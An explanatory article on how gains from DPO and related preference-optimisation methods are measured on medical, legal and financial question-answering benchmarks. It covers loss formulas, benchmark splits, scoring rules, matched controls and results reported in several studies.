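# Measuring gains from preference-optimisation fine-tuning on domain question-answering benchmarks

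## What is preference optimisation, and what does a question-answering benchmark measure?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons or ratings of answers so that it favours the better ones. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI used it to help turn from a text predictor into a usable assistant. Researchers now also use it in specialist fields such as medicine, law and finance, where they usually judge the result with a question-answering benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They count the model's correct answers before and after training and publish the difference as a gain. The interpretation of that gain depends on what the training changes in the model and what the benchmark counts as correct.

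### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base completing an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

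Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to questions, still by predicting one token at a time. The preference stage usually follows. Its training signal applies to whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid, which imitation alone does not provide. Lambert describes this stage as mostly changing style, with a smaller improvement in capabilities. A large jump in medical accuracy from preference training would therefore be somewhat surprising and worth checking.

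Training recipes vary a good deal. OpenAI trained its 2022 model InstructGPT on roughly 10,000 SFT examples, about 33,000 prompts with compared answers, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek put a long RLVR run near the beginning of its recipe for the R1 model and did more SFT afterwards. The starting model, meaning the checkpoint from which the preference stage begins, may therefore be fresh from SFT or a released chat model that has already gone through several rounds of preference training and RLVR, so "before preference training" does not identify a particular kind of model.

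### One preference pair

A medical exam question from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the data. It describes a 27-year-old man who has had painful urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex while travelling. He has no lesions or rash. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer key lists *Chlamydia trachomatis* as correct.

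Suppose a model produces two answers to this question. The first is chlamydia, based on the recent exposure and on the white cells with a negative culture, which suggest an organism that routine cultures miss. The second is syphilis, based on the exposure but without accounting for the absence of any lesion. A preference pair would store the question with both answers, the first marked as chosen and the second as rejected.

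A physician, a larger model, or a program that compares the final letter with the key could do the marking. In some recipes nobody compares the two texts, and the label depends on where each answer came from. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, the chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, built artificial pairs by treating a larger model's answer as preferred and the dataset's original answer as rejected.

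"Preferred" means "correct" only if the people who built the preference pairs chose answers for correctness. Both answers in a pair can pick chlamydia, for example, and differ only in clarity. Even when the chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, they will differ in other ways, such as length, layout, or whether the last line states the letter of the selected option. Training acts on all of these differences at once.

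### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs directly, without a separate model to score answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it with this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

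- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model.
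- $g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities in the model in training, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the method ties the model to the reference.

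In words: the loss falls as the trained model's gap between the chosen and the rejected answer grows beyond the reference model's gap.

The formula comes from an older two-step method, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. The second step is to find the model that maximises reward while staying close to the reference model. The solution is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the reward equals $\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the question, so it cancels when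 one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same question. The resulting difference is the expression inside the DPO loss.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer in the chlamydia pair a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, a gap of −2. Training starts from the reference model, so the two models' gaps are equal at first and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training then moves the chosen answer to −42 and the rejected answer to −50, the trained model's gap becomes +8, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(1), about 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the update grows with how badly the model misorders it, and here the weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.27.

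In this example, the chosen answer became about seven times less probable while the loss more than halved. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Where the lost probability goes is not well understood. In an exam, the model writes its own answer, which need not resemble either text in the pair, so a falling DPO loss is no substitute for a test of accuracy. The original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues did not test accuracy either; they applied DPO to sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

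### Related methods

Papers on domain question answering use several methods related to DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys these methods, and Karouzos and colleagues compare most of them on the same tasks.

- **KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, only a label on each answer as desirable or undesirable.
- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer a term that favours it over the rejected one, all in one stage and without a reference model.
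- **SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, compares log-probabilities averaged per token so that length counts for less, and asks for a minimum margin between the two answers.
- **Reward-model RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores while a penalty keeps it near the reference.
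- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The last of these, GRPO, can mislead a reader because it specifies how the model learns from scores but not where the scores come from. It is preference optimisation when a reward model supplies the scores, as in the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, and RLVR when an answer-checking program does. ORPO causes a different difficulty, since a single-stage run leaves no SFT checkpoint to compare with the final model. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important to the results than the initial model and the data.

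### Where the benchmark questions come from

A benchmark is normally split into a training set for adjusting the model, a validation (or development) set for choosing settings such as β or when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. If a team chooses its settings using test scores, it is using the test set as a second validation set. With small datasets, researchers sometimes use cross-validation instead. They divide the questions into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

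MedQA, the source of the chlamydia question, contains exam and practice questions for medical licensing in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most English-language work uses the 12,723 American questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues removed one wrong option from each question to leave four, deleted duplicates and split the questions at random. A random split can still put similar questions in both the training and test sets. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) guarded against this in MedMCQA, a collection of 193,155 questions for Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. The training questions come from mock tests, the validation questions from one real national exam and the test questions from another. Pal and colleagues also removed validation and test questions whose wording nearly matched that of another question in the collection. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks,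 still includes MedMCQA.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a different kind of task, built from research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two medical-degree candidates labelled 1,000 of these questions, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Half of the labelled questions are used for cross-validation and half for testing. The dataset also includes 211,300 automatically generated questions for training, 92.8% of which have the answer "yes".

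MMLU is a general test that includes medical subjects. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students gather 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a study of a medical system that retrieves documents, reports 1,089 questions in MMLU's medical subset. MMLU has no conventional training set, only five questions per subject to use as examples in the prompt. A team tuning a model for the medical subjects must therefore get preference pairs from elsewhere, and MedQA is an obvious source because it draws on the same licensing exam.

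In law, *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) introduced CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions generated by a program. The program found places where a US judge cites an earlier case and summarises its holding (the legal rule it established), removed the summary, and offered it alongside four similar holdings from other cases. In finance, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write the questions for *FinQA*, which are about company earnings reports. Answering them requires calculation, and no options are given.

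| Benchmark | Questions | Form of answer | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 12,723 | one of four | 10,178 / 1,272 / 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | one of four | 182,822 / 4,183 / 6,150 |
| PubMedQA (labelled) | 1,000 | yes, no, maybe | 500 for cross-validation / 500 test |
| MMLU (all subjects) | 15,908 | one of four | 5 examples per subject / 1,540 / 14,079 |
| CaseHOLD | 53,137 | one of five | ten-fold cross-validation |
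| FinQA | 8,281 | calculated result | 6,251 / 883 / 1,147, no shared reports |

### Accuracy and gain

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Written out for a model $M$, a question set $Q$ and a scoring rule $s$:

$$A(M; Q, s) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} s\big(M(q), a_q\big)$$

Here $M(q)$ is the model's output on question $q$, $a_q$ is the answer in the key, and $s$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reported gain is the tuned model's accuracy minus the comparison model's, in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 5 points, which is a relative increase of 10%.

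A score or a gain is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark's baseline and the size of its test set. Random guessing averages 25% on a four-option benchmark and 20% on the five-option CaseHOLD. Answering "yes" every time scores 55.2% on PubMedQA. A 5-point gain is a net 25 more correct answers on PubMedQA, about 64 on MedQA and about 308 on MedMCQA.

A benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule, which is easier to overlook. To score GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer. UnifiedQA, the other main model in their tests, wrote out text, and they took the option that shared the most tokens with that text. Many evaluations now let the model write freely and use an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the text and compares it with the key. FinQA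 has two official rules. One checks the final result, and the other checks the steps of the calculation, because a model can reach a right result by chance. When Chen and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to two outside professionals, the pair averaged 91.16% by the first rule and 87.49% by the second.

An invented example shows how this affects a gain. It uses two sets of 100 four-option questions and three models: the starting model, the tuned model, and a matched SFT control. The control is a copy of the starting model given supervised training on the same questions, with a comparable budget but no preference objective. The strict rule accepts an answer letter only on a final line of its own, while the lenient rule accepts it anywhere in the response.

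| Correct answers out of 100 | Starting model | Matched SFT control | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, strict rule | 50 | 63 | 64 |
| First set, lenient rule | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Second set, lenient rule | 41 | 42 | 40 |

On the first question set, the tuned model gains 14 points over the starting model under the strict rule and 2 under the lenient one. It gains 1 point over the control under either rule. On the second set, it scores 1 point below the starting model. A paper could accurately report any of these figures as "the gain from preference optimisation". A gain depends on the two models compared, the question set and the scoring procedure, so a paper that omits any of these has not fully stated its result.

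### Evidence from RLVR

Much of the best work on whether such gains are real has studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often in mathematics, and has little to do with medicine or preference pairs. RLVR uses a different training signal from preference optimisation because it checks whether an answer is correct. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and a program extracts the final number from its answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. A preference pair records only that one text is better than another, and the better one may still be wrong.

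Still, a benchmark scores DPO and RLVR models the same way, so findings about the test itself should carry over fairly well between the two. These include findings about weak comparison models, strict answer extractors, too few questions, and test questions that were already in the pretraining data.

Findings about what RLVR training does are less safe to transfer to preference training. In RLVR, the checking program often extracts answers in the same way as the benchmark, so the model is rewarded throughout training for writing its answer where a program will look for it. Preference training rewards this only if the chosen and rejected responses differ in where they put the answer. According to Lambert, RLVR can also make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions, while instruction tuning makes one or two. The extra passes give a model far more opportunity to memorise the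 questions. The subject also matters, because a numerical answer in mathematics is hard to guess, while a random guess at a four-option medical question is right a quarter of the time. An RLVR result from mathematics is a good reason to run the same check on a DPO-tuned medical model, but it gives little idea of how large the effect will be there.

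## What gains have been reported on domain questions, and what does the training change?

Many papers that report large gains on domain questions measure the combined effect of adding specialist text, then SFT, then preference training, compared with a general chat model. A few publish scores after every stage, which shows what the preference stage added by itself. In two medical projects of very different sizes, DPO added 1.4 points to average accuracy.

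### UltraMedical

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *UltraMedical*, trained Meta's Llama 3 models with medical SFT and then on preference data. For that data, eight models answered each of about 100,000 medical questions and instructions. The eight included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several open models and the team's own SFT model. A newer version of GPT-4 then scored and ranked the answers. The top answer became the chosen one, with ties going to GPT-4's answer, and a random lower-ranked answer became the rejected one.

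Three biomedical experts later checked 1,000 pairs held back for testing and kept 777, dropping pairs they disagreed on or in which both answers were wrong. The training pairs, which had no such review, probably contain a fair amount of noise too.

The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues trained one version on medical data alone and another on medical data mixed with general instructions. The rows from clinical knowledge to college medicine are MMLU subjects.

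| Test | Medical data: SFT → DPO | Mixed data: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.3 → 73.7 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
| MedMCQA | 61.5 → 63.6 | 62.0 → 63.6 |
| PubMedQA | 77.0 → 78.2 | 79.2 → 79.4 |
| Clinical knowledge | 78.9 → 76.2 | 75.8 → 78.1 |
| Medical genetics | 78.0 → 88.0 | 83.0 → 84.0 |
| Anatomy | 74.1 → 75.6 | 73.3 → 71.9 |
| Professional medicine | 83.8 → 83.8 | 83.5 → 86.8 |
| College biology | 78.5 → 79.9 | 81.2 → 80.6 |
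| College medicine | 71.7 → 70.5 | 70.5 → 76.3 |
| Average | 75.20 → 76.61 | 75.90 → 77.29 |

Both versions gain 1.4 points on average, but mostly on different tests. With medical data alone, a ten-point rise in medical genetics accounts for most of the gain, and the average of the other eight tests rises by only 0.3. With mixed data, genetics rises by one point and college medicine contributes the most. The six MMLU subjects together have 1,089 questions, yet each subject counts as much in the average as MedMCQA, which has 4,183. MedMCQA scores rise by 2.1 and 1.6 points, which is better evidence that DPO had an effect. On MedQA the gain is 0.4 points, or about five questions.

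The finished model's gain looks much larger when measured against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version, which averages 68.56. With medical data alone, the finished model scores 8 points higher, and SFT accounts for 6.6 of those points. Meta's chat model is also not the starting model, since Zhang and colleagues began from the base version.

At 70 billion parameters, DPO on medical data raised the average score from 84.62 to 85.57, with a larger gain of 3.1 points on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements from preference training "not particularly significant". They think the main reason is that other models wrote the answers in the pairs. When they had the tuned 8B model write its own answers and a reward model label them, the average reached 77.51, only 0.2 points above ordinary DPO.

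### MedLLM

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, ran DPO on a model with 0.1 billion parameters, eighty times smaller. They built the preference pairs from the benchmarks' training splits by pairing the correct option with each wrong one, so a four-option question yields three pairs. The pairs contain only the options, with no reasoning. They trained a separate SFT model for each of MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA, then ran DPO on each model. MMLU has no training set, so they tested the MedMCQA model on it. At test time, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

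| Test | SFT | DPO | Change | Score with no medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 33.9 | 34.9 | +1.0 | 25 (guessing) |
| MedQA | 26.6 | 28.1 | +1.5 | 25 (guessing) |
| PubMedQA | 57.9 | 58.2 | +0.3 | 55.2 (always "yes") |
| MMLU, nine medical subjects | 29.7 | 32.4 | +2.7 | 25 (guessing) |
| Average | 37.0 | 38.4 | +1.4 | |

The paper's text is inconsistent with its tables in two places. One passage describes the MMLU change as a slight regression, but both tables that include it show a rise of 2.7 points. The abstract says the model is within 2.9 points of a medically adapted 7B model on questions with a supporting text, but the one in the results, PMC-LLaMA, scores 72.9% on PubMedQA, 14.7 points higher. The tables are consistent with each other, so they are safer to rely on than the text.

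These scores are close to what a model could get without any medical knowledge, and they vary about as much with the choice of SFT checkpoint as with DPO. SFT-only models scored between 25.8% and 27.8% on MedQA, depending on the amount of medical text in their pretraining, and the best of them was 0.3 points below the DPO model. An SFT model with no medical pretraining scored 31.1% on MMLU, and using it as the baseline would halve the gain there. The paper's leakage check, which found no exact copies of benchmark questions in the medical pretraining text, does not address these problems.

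### Margin against accuracy

The log-probability margin is the more informative result in *MedLLM*. It is the average amount by which the correct option's log-probability exceeds a wrong option's. DPO barely changed accuracy but raised the margin from 0.1037 to 0.5403, a factor of 5.2. The correct option went from about 1.1 times as likely as a typical wrong one to about 1.7 times as likely.

The two measures respond to different things. For a question $q$ with $K$ options, of which $a_*$ is correct, let $d_k = \log p(a_*\mid q) - \log p(a_k\mid q)$ be the gap between the correct option and wrong option $k$. Then

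$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq *} d_k, \qquad \text{the model is right} \iff \min_{k\neq *} d_k > 0$$

The margin is the average gap. Accuracy depends only on whether the smallest gap, the one to the strongest wrong option, is above zero.

The chlamydia question from MedQA can show the difference. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Chlamydia (correct) | Syphilis | Tuberculosis | Lupus | Margin | Model's answer |
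|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 | syphilis |
| After DPO | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.67 | syphilis |
| After slightly more DPO | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.75 | chlamydia |

Between the first two rows, the margin quadruples and the DPO loss falls on all three pairs. The answer is still wrong because nearly all of the improvement came from making tuberculosis and lupus less likely, and the model was not going to choose either of them. A further 5% increase in the margin then changes the answer, because chlamydia becomes more likely than syphilis. If the model already answers a question correctly, a larger margin cannot improve accuracy on it.

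In DPO, a pair's weight in the update depends on how far the log-probability gap between its preferred and rejected answers has moved from the reference model's gap. At the start of training, every pair therefore has a weight of 0.5, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. With β = 0.1, as in *MedLLM*, a pair whose gap has widened by 2 still has a weight of 0.45. Much of the training therefore goes to pairs that the model clearly ranked correctly from the start.

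*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports the same behaviour in general chat data. Three models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained on human comparisons of assistant replies, with three random seeds each. The loss fell steadily, but before the models began to overfit, DPO rarely corrected pairs of replies that the model had ranked in the wrong order. It mostly widened the gap between replies already in the right order.

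This tendency has exceptions. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used DPO to train a model to tell better legal answers from worse ones. The share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose by 15.9 points on one test and 35.3 on another, compared with 3.5 and 1.9 for a matched SFT control. DPO can therefore reverse many rankings, at least when the training pairs resemble the test pairs, as they did here. However, the tests had the model rank two given texts, which the DPO loss rewards, rather than write an answer.

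Zhang and colleagues also had each model write ten answers per question and took the most common one. Under this majority vote, DPO's lead over SFT disappeared in all four comparisons, which covered both model sizes and both data mixes. The 8B model trained on medical data, for example, averaged 78.33 after SFT and 78.28 after DPO. A plausible reading is that the SFT models already favoured the right answer on the questions where DPO had gained, but did not always give it on a single try, and that DPO made single answers more reliable rather than adding medical knowledge. This is still useful, because generating one answer takes a tenth of the compute of generating ten.

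*Sequent-Prover* (2026), which studies formal reasoning that a program can check, reports a similar result. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone another 8. DPO's consistent gains were in how reliably the model solved a problem and in the quality of its reasoning.

### Clinical tasks with larger gains

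Some reported medical gains from DPO are much larger. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO on several clinical tasks. The F1 scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower them.

| Task | Llama 3 8B: before / SFT / DPO | Mistral 7B: before / SFT / DPO |
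|---|---|---|
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
| Summaries of hospital notes (rating out of 5) | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.66 |
| Whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Whether a note describes a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |

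(For Mistral's SFT score on who should answer, the abstract has 0.52 and the results section 0.58.)

The exam questions came from MedQA with the options removed. At least two physicians graded each answer, and they agreed 97.2% of the time. DPO gained 8 and 7 points over SFT, equivalent to roughly 33 and 29 of the 410 test questions. These gains are far larger than the 0.4 points on ordinary MedQA in *UltraMedical*.

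The difference has a few possible explanations. The task is much harder without answer options, which left more room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 7% here, compared with 60.9% on ordinary MedQA in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The SFT stage was also far smaller, with 4,095 training questions against some 410,000 medical instructions. The rejected answer in each pair was one of the exam's own wrong options, which the model had not seen during SFT. DPO may also have helped just by giving the model more training on the same questions, and only a matched SFT control could rule that out.

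Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, which is enough for easy tasks, while DPO enables deeper comprehension. Their experiments measured scores and did not test this idea. On the urinary infection task, SFT had already reached 0.98, so DPO had little room to improve the score, whether or not it aids comprehension. An earlier version of the study, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, included another task with a clear rule, diagnosing the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values. Both models began with an F1 of 0.18. SFT did not help, and DPO did not improve the score significantly. This result counts against the view that SFT is sufficient for simple, rule-based tasks. The journal version omits the task.

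### DPO and GRPO on statistics questions

Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, compared DPO with GRPO while building a statistics assistant from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Their domain test has 287 five-option questions in the style of the US Advanced Placement statistics exam, so each is worth 0.35 percentage points. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, to see whether specialising harmed general ability.

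Zeng and Huang applied both DPO and GRPO to only one of their preferred SFT checkpoints. That checkpoint scored 39.72% on statistics. DPO raised this to 40.07%, one more correct answer, and three settings of GRPO raised it to between 40.07% and 40.42%, one or two more. On school mathematics, DPO lowered the score by 0.7 points and GRPO by between 1.4 and 4.6. Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO consistently outperformed GRPO. Their figures support this for general ability, on that one checkpoint, but not for statistics.

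Zeng and Huang's final model answers 11 more statistics questions correctly than the chat model they started from. It gained ten of these through SFT and one through DPO. DPO helped more in school mathematics, where it restored about 4 points lost during SFT, perhaps because about half of the preference pairs were mathematical. But when they started from the base model instead of the chat model, DPO lowered the mathematics score by 6 points in one training sequence and more than 9 in another.

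### Law, finance and telecommunications

In law, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) compared several preference methods after SFT on two models. On the percentage measure it reports for LegalHallBench, DPO added 0.5 points on one model and 1.8 on the other. SimPO added 4.3 and 4.5, and HIPO, the paper's own variant, added 3.2 and 11.4. The choice of method made more difference here than Lambert's general view of algorithms suggests.

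In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) focused on how preference pairs are built and selected. An auditing model diagnoses the mistake in a small model's answer, and a larger teacher model then writes one answer that repeats this type of mistake and another that corrects it. A pair is kept only if the small model's confidence is higher for the flawed answer. This focuses training on pairs that the small model ranks wrongly, which ordinary DPO tends to leave uncorrected. Li and colleagues report that DPO beat SFT alone in every setting they compared.

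Their largest gains, though, are over models with no legal training. On yes/no questions about privacy policies, a 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 30% to 81%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a lack of legal knowledge cannot be the only reason for the low starting score. The same model reached only 59% when the teacher was GPT-4o instead of an open Qwen model.

Other legal and financial papers measure something other than correctness. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO cut needless refusals to 1.5% on Australian legal questions. DPO also raised BERTScore, a measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, by 0.055, but the comparison is with the untuned model, not an SFT model. *AlignTune* (2026) compares SFT with DPO on wealth-management advice and reports that BERTScore rose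 from 0.9134 after SFT to 0.9142 after DPO. The paper interprets this as a sign of superior tone and accuracy, but a difference of 0.0008 is weak evidence for that claim.

The choice of measure can even decide which method wins. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, trained models on questions about EU financial regulation, with rejected answers that cited the wrong law or invented a provision. Three model judges scored answers to 100 test questions, and SFT came out on top. When Rakhmasari and colleagues compared the citations with those in the official answers, SFT had the lowest F1, while DPO and GRPO had the highest of the fine-tuned models. The SFT model wrote longer answers with three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. (The "GRPO" in this paper is group robust preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that happens to share its initials with the reinforcement-learning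 algorithm.)

Preference training can also reduce factual recall. *FocalPO* (2025) reports that DPO raised a model's average on a set of general benchmarks but lowered its scores on MMLU and school mathematics. *QuantEval* (2026) reports a similar but milder effect in finance with GRPO, which lowered accuracy on knowledge questions from 53.2% after SFT to 52.2% and raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 47.8% to 48.4%.

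Larger models do not consistently gain more or less. In *UltraMedical*, the average gain was smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion when the data were all medical. In *FinTrace* (2026), which trained models to use financial software tools, the larger model gained more. DPO was slightly worse than SFT at 8 billion parameters but gave the largest improvement in final answers at 32 billion. *FinTrace* used the SFT model's own attempts as rejected examples, so training acted on mistakes the model actually makes.

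In telecommunications, the clearest stage-by-stage results come from RLVR. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) reports an average of 75.2% on seven tests after SFT and 82.1% after reinforcement learning with DAPO, a method related to GRPO. The score on TeleLogs, a test of diagnosing network faults, rose from 42% to 75% and accounted for about two thirds of that gain. The score on TeleQnA, which is more like an ordinary knowledge exam, rose from 83.5% to 84.3%. A follow-up paper, also called *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), reports average gains over SFT of 6 to 9 points at three model sizes. These results are little guide to how much DPO would add, but the uneven gains are a good reason to look at each test separately in a preference study, as is the genetics score in *UltraMedical*.

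### How far preference labels can take a model

Better preference pairs might produce larger gains. However, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even with unlimited, error-free pairs collected during training, the resulting model can fall far short of the best one obtainable from the same pretraining.

A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose a model can answer either quickly or carefully, and cannot tell in advance which a question needs. On two questions the quick answer is worth 1.0 and the careful one 0.9. On a third the quick answer is worth 0 and the careful one 0.9. The quick style wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful style is worth more in total, 2.7 against 2.0. If the careful answer were instead worth 0 on the first two questions and 0.1 on the third, every comparison would have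 the same winner, but the quick style would be worth more in total, 2.0 against 0.1. A training method that uses only comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot choose the better style in both.

Zhao and colleagues generalise this by treating a pretrained model as a fixed set of $m$ abilities. Training afterwards can change only which ability handles which question. For any such model and any training method, they show that there is some measure of answer quality for which

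$$\frac{\text{quality of the best reachable model}}{\text{quality of the model trained on preferences}} \;\geq\; c\sqrt{m}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This is a worst case, since the theorem guarantees that a bad measure of quality exists and not that a typical one is bad. It also assumes that there are far more possible questions than abilities, that the model cannot distinguish every kind of question, and that quality comes in fine degrees.

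Noise in the labels can help. If people choose the better answer more consistently when the difference in quality is larger, the rate of disagreement indicates how large that difference is. Earlier work showed that this information can be enough to find the best model under the version of Bradley–Terry that DPO assumes. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that real labels follow that version, and they prove that the problem remains under a different one.

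Much of this argument does not apply to exam questions, because their answers are either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest coarser labels as a remedy where success is binary, along with a small number of actual scores. Pairs built from an answer key, as in *MedLLM* and the exam task of Savage and colleagues, already have coarse labels, so the theorem does not explain why the gains in *MedLLM* were small. The theorem is more relevant to *UltraMedical*, where GPT-4 could rank one correct answer above another for its style.

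An experiment in the same paper shows how such a preference might do harm. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one that reconsidered its steps and one that went straight to the result. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the direct answer for a substantial majority of the questions. Labels like these would teach a model to check its work less, although reconsidering is one of the habits that RLVR reinforces in models that reason well. It is not known whether the same happens with long clinical cases, but a simple test would need only a labeller and pairs of correct answers to the same case.

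## What should the tuned model be compared with?

Only 1.4 points of the *UltraMedical* model's 8-point lead over Meta's chat model came after SFT. Even that figure may overstate the effect of the preference objective, because it includes whatever a bit more SFT would have added. Papers commonly compare a tuned model with its starting model or with an unrelated published model. Comparisons with a matched SFT control, or with the starting model using its own best prompt, are rarer and usually more informative.

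### What each comparison isolates

A comparison with the starting model measures the combined effect of everything that changed after that checkpoint, including the preference objective, further training on the benchmark's kind of question and practice at its answer format. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters. One 7-billion-parameter model in the study began with an F1 score of 0.43, rose to 0.67 after SFT and reached 0.71 after DPO. The gain is 0.29 when measured from the starting model and 0.05 when measured from the SFT model. The "base" model was itself a released version of OLMo 2 that had already been through DPO on general data.

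A matched SFT control separates the preference objective from the extra training. If $S$ is the starting model, $C$ the control and $T$ the tuned model, then

$$A(T) - A(S) = \underbrace{[A(C) - A(S)]}_{\text{extra supervised training}} + \underbrace{[A(T) - A(C)]}_{\text{preference objective}}$$

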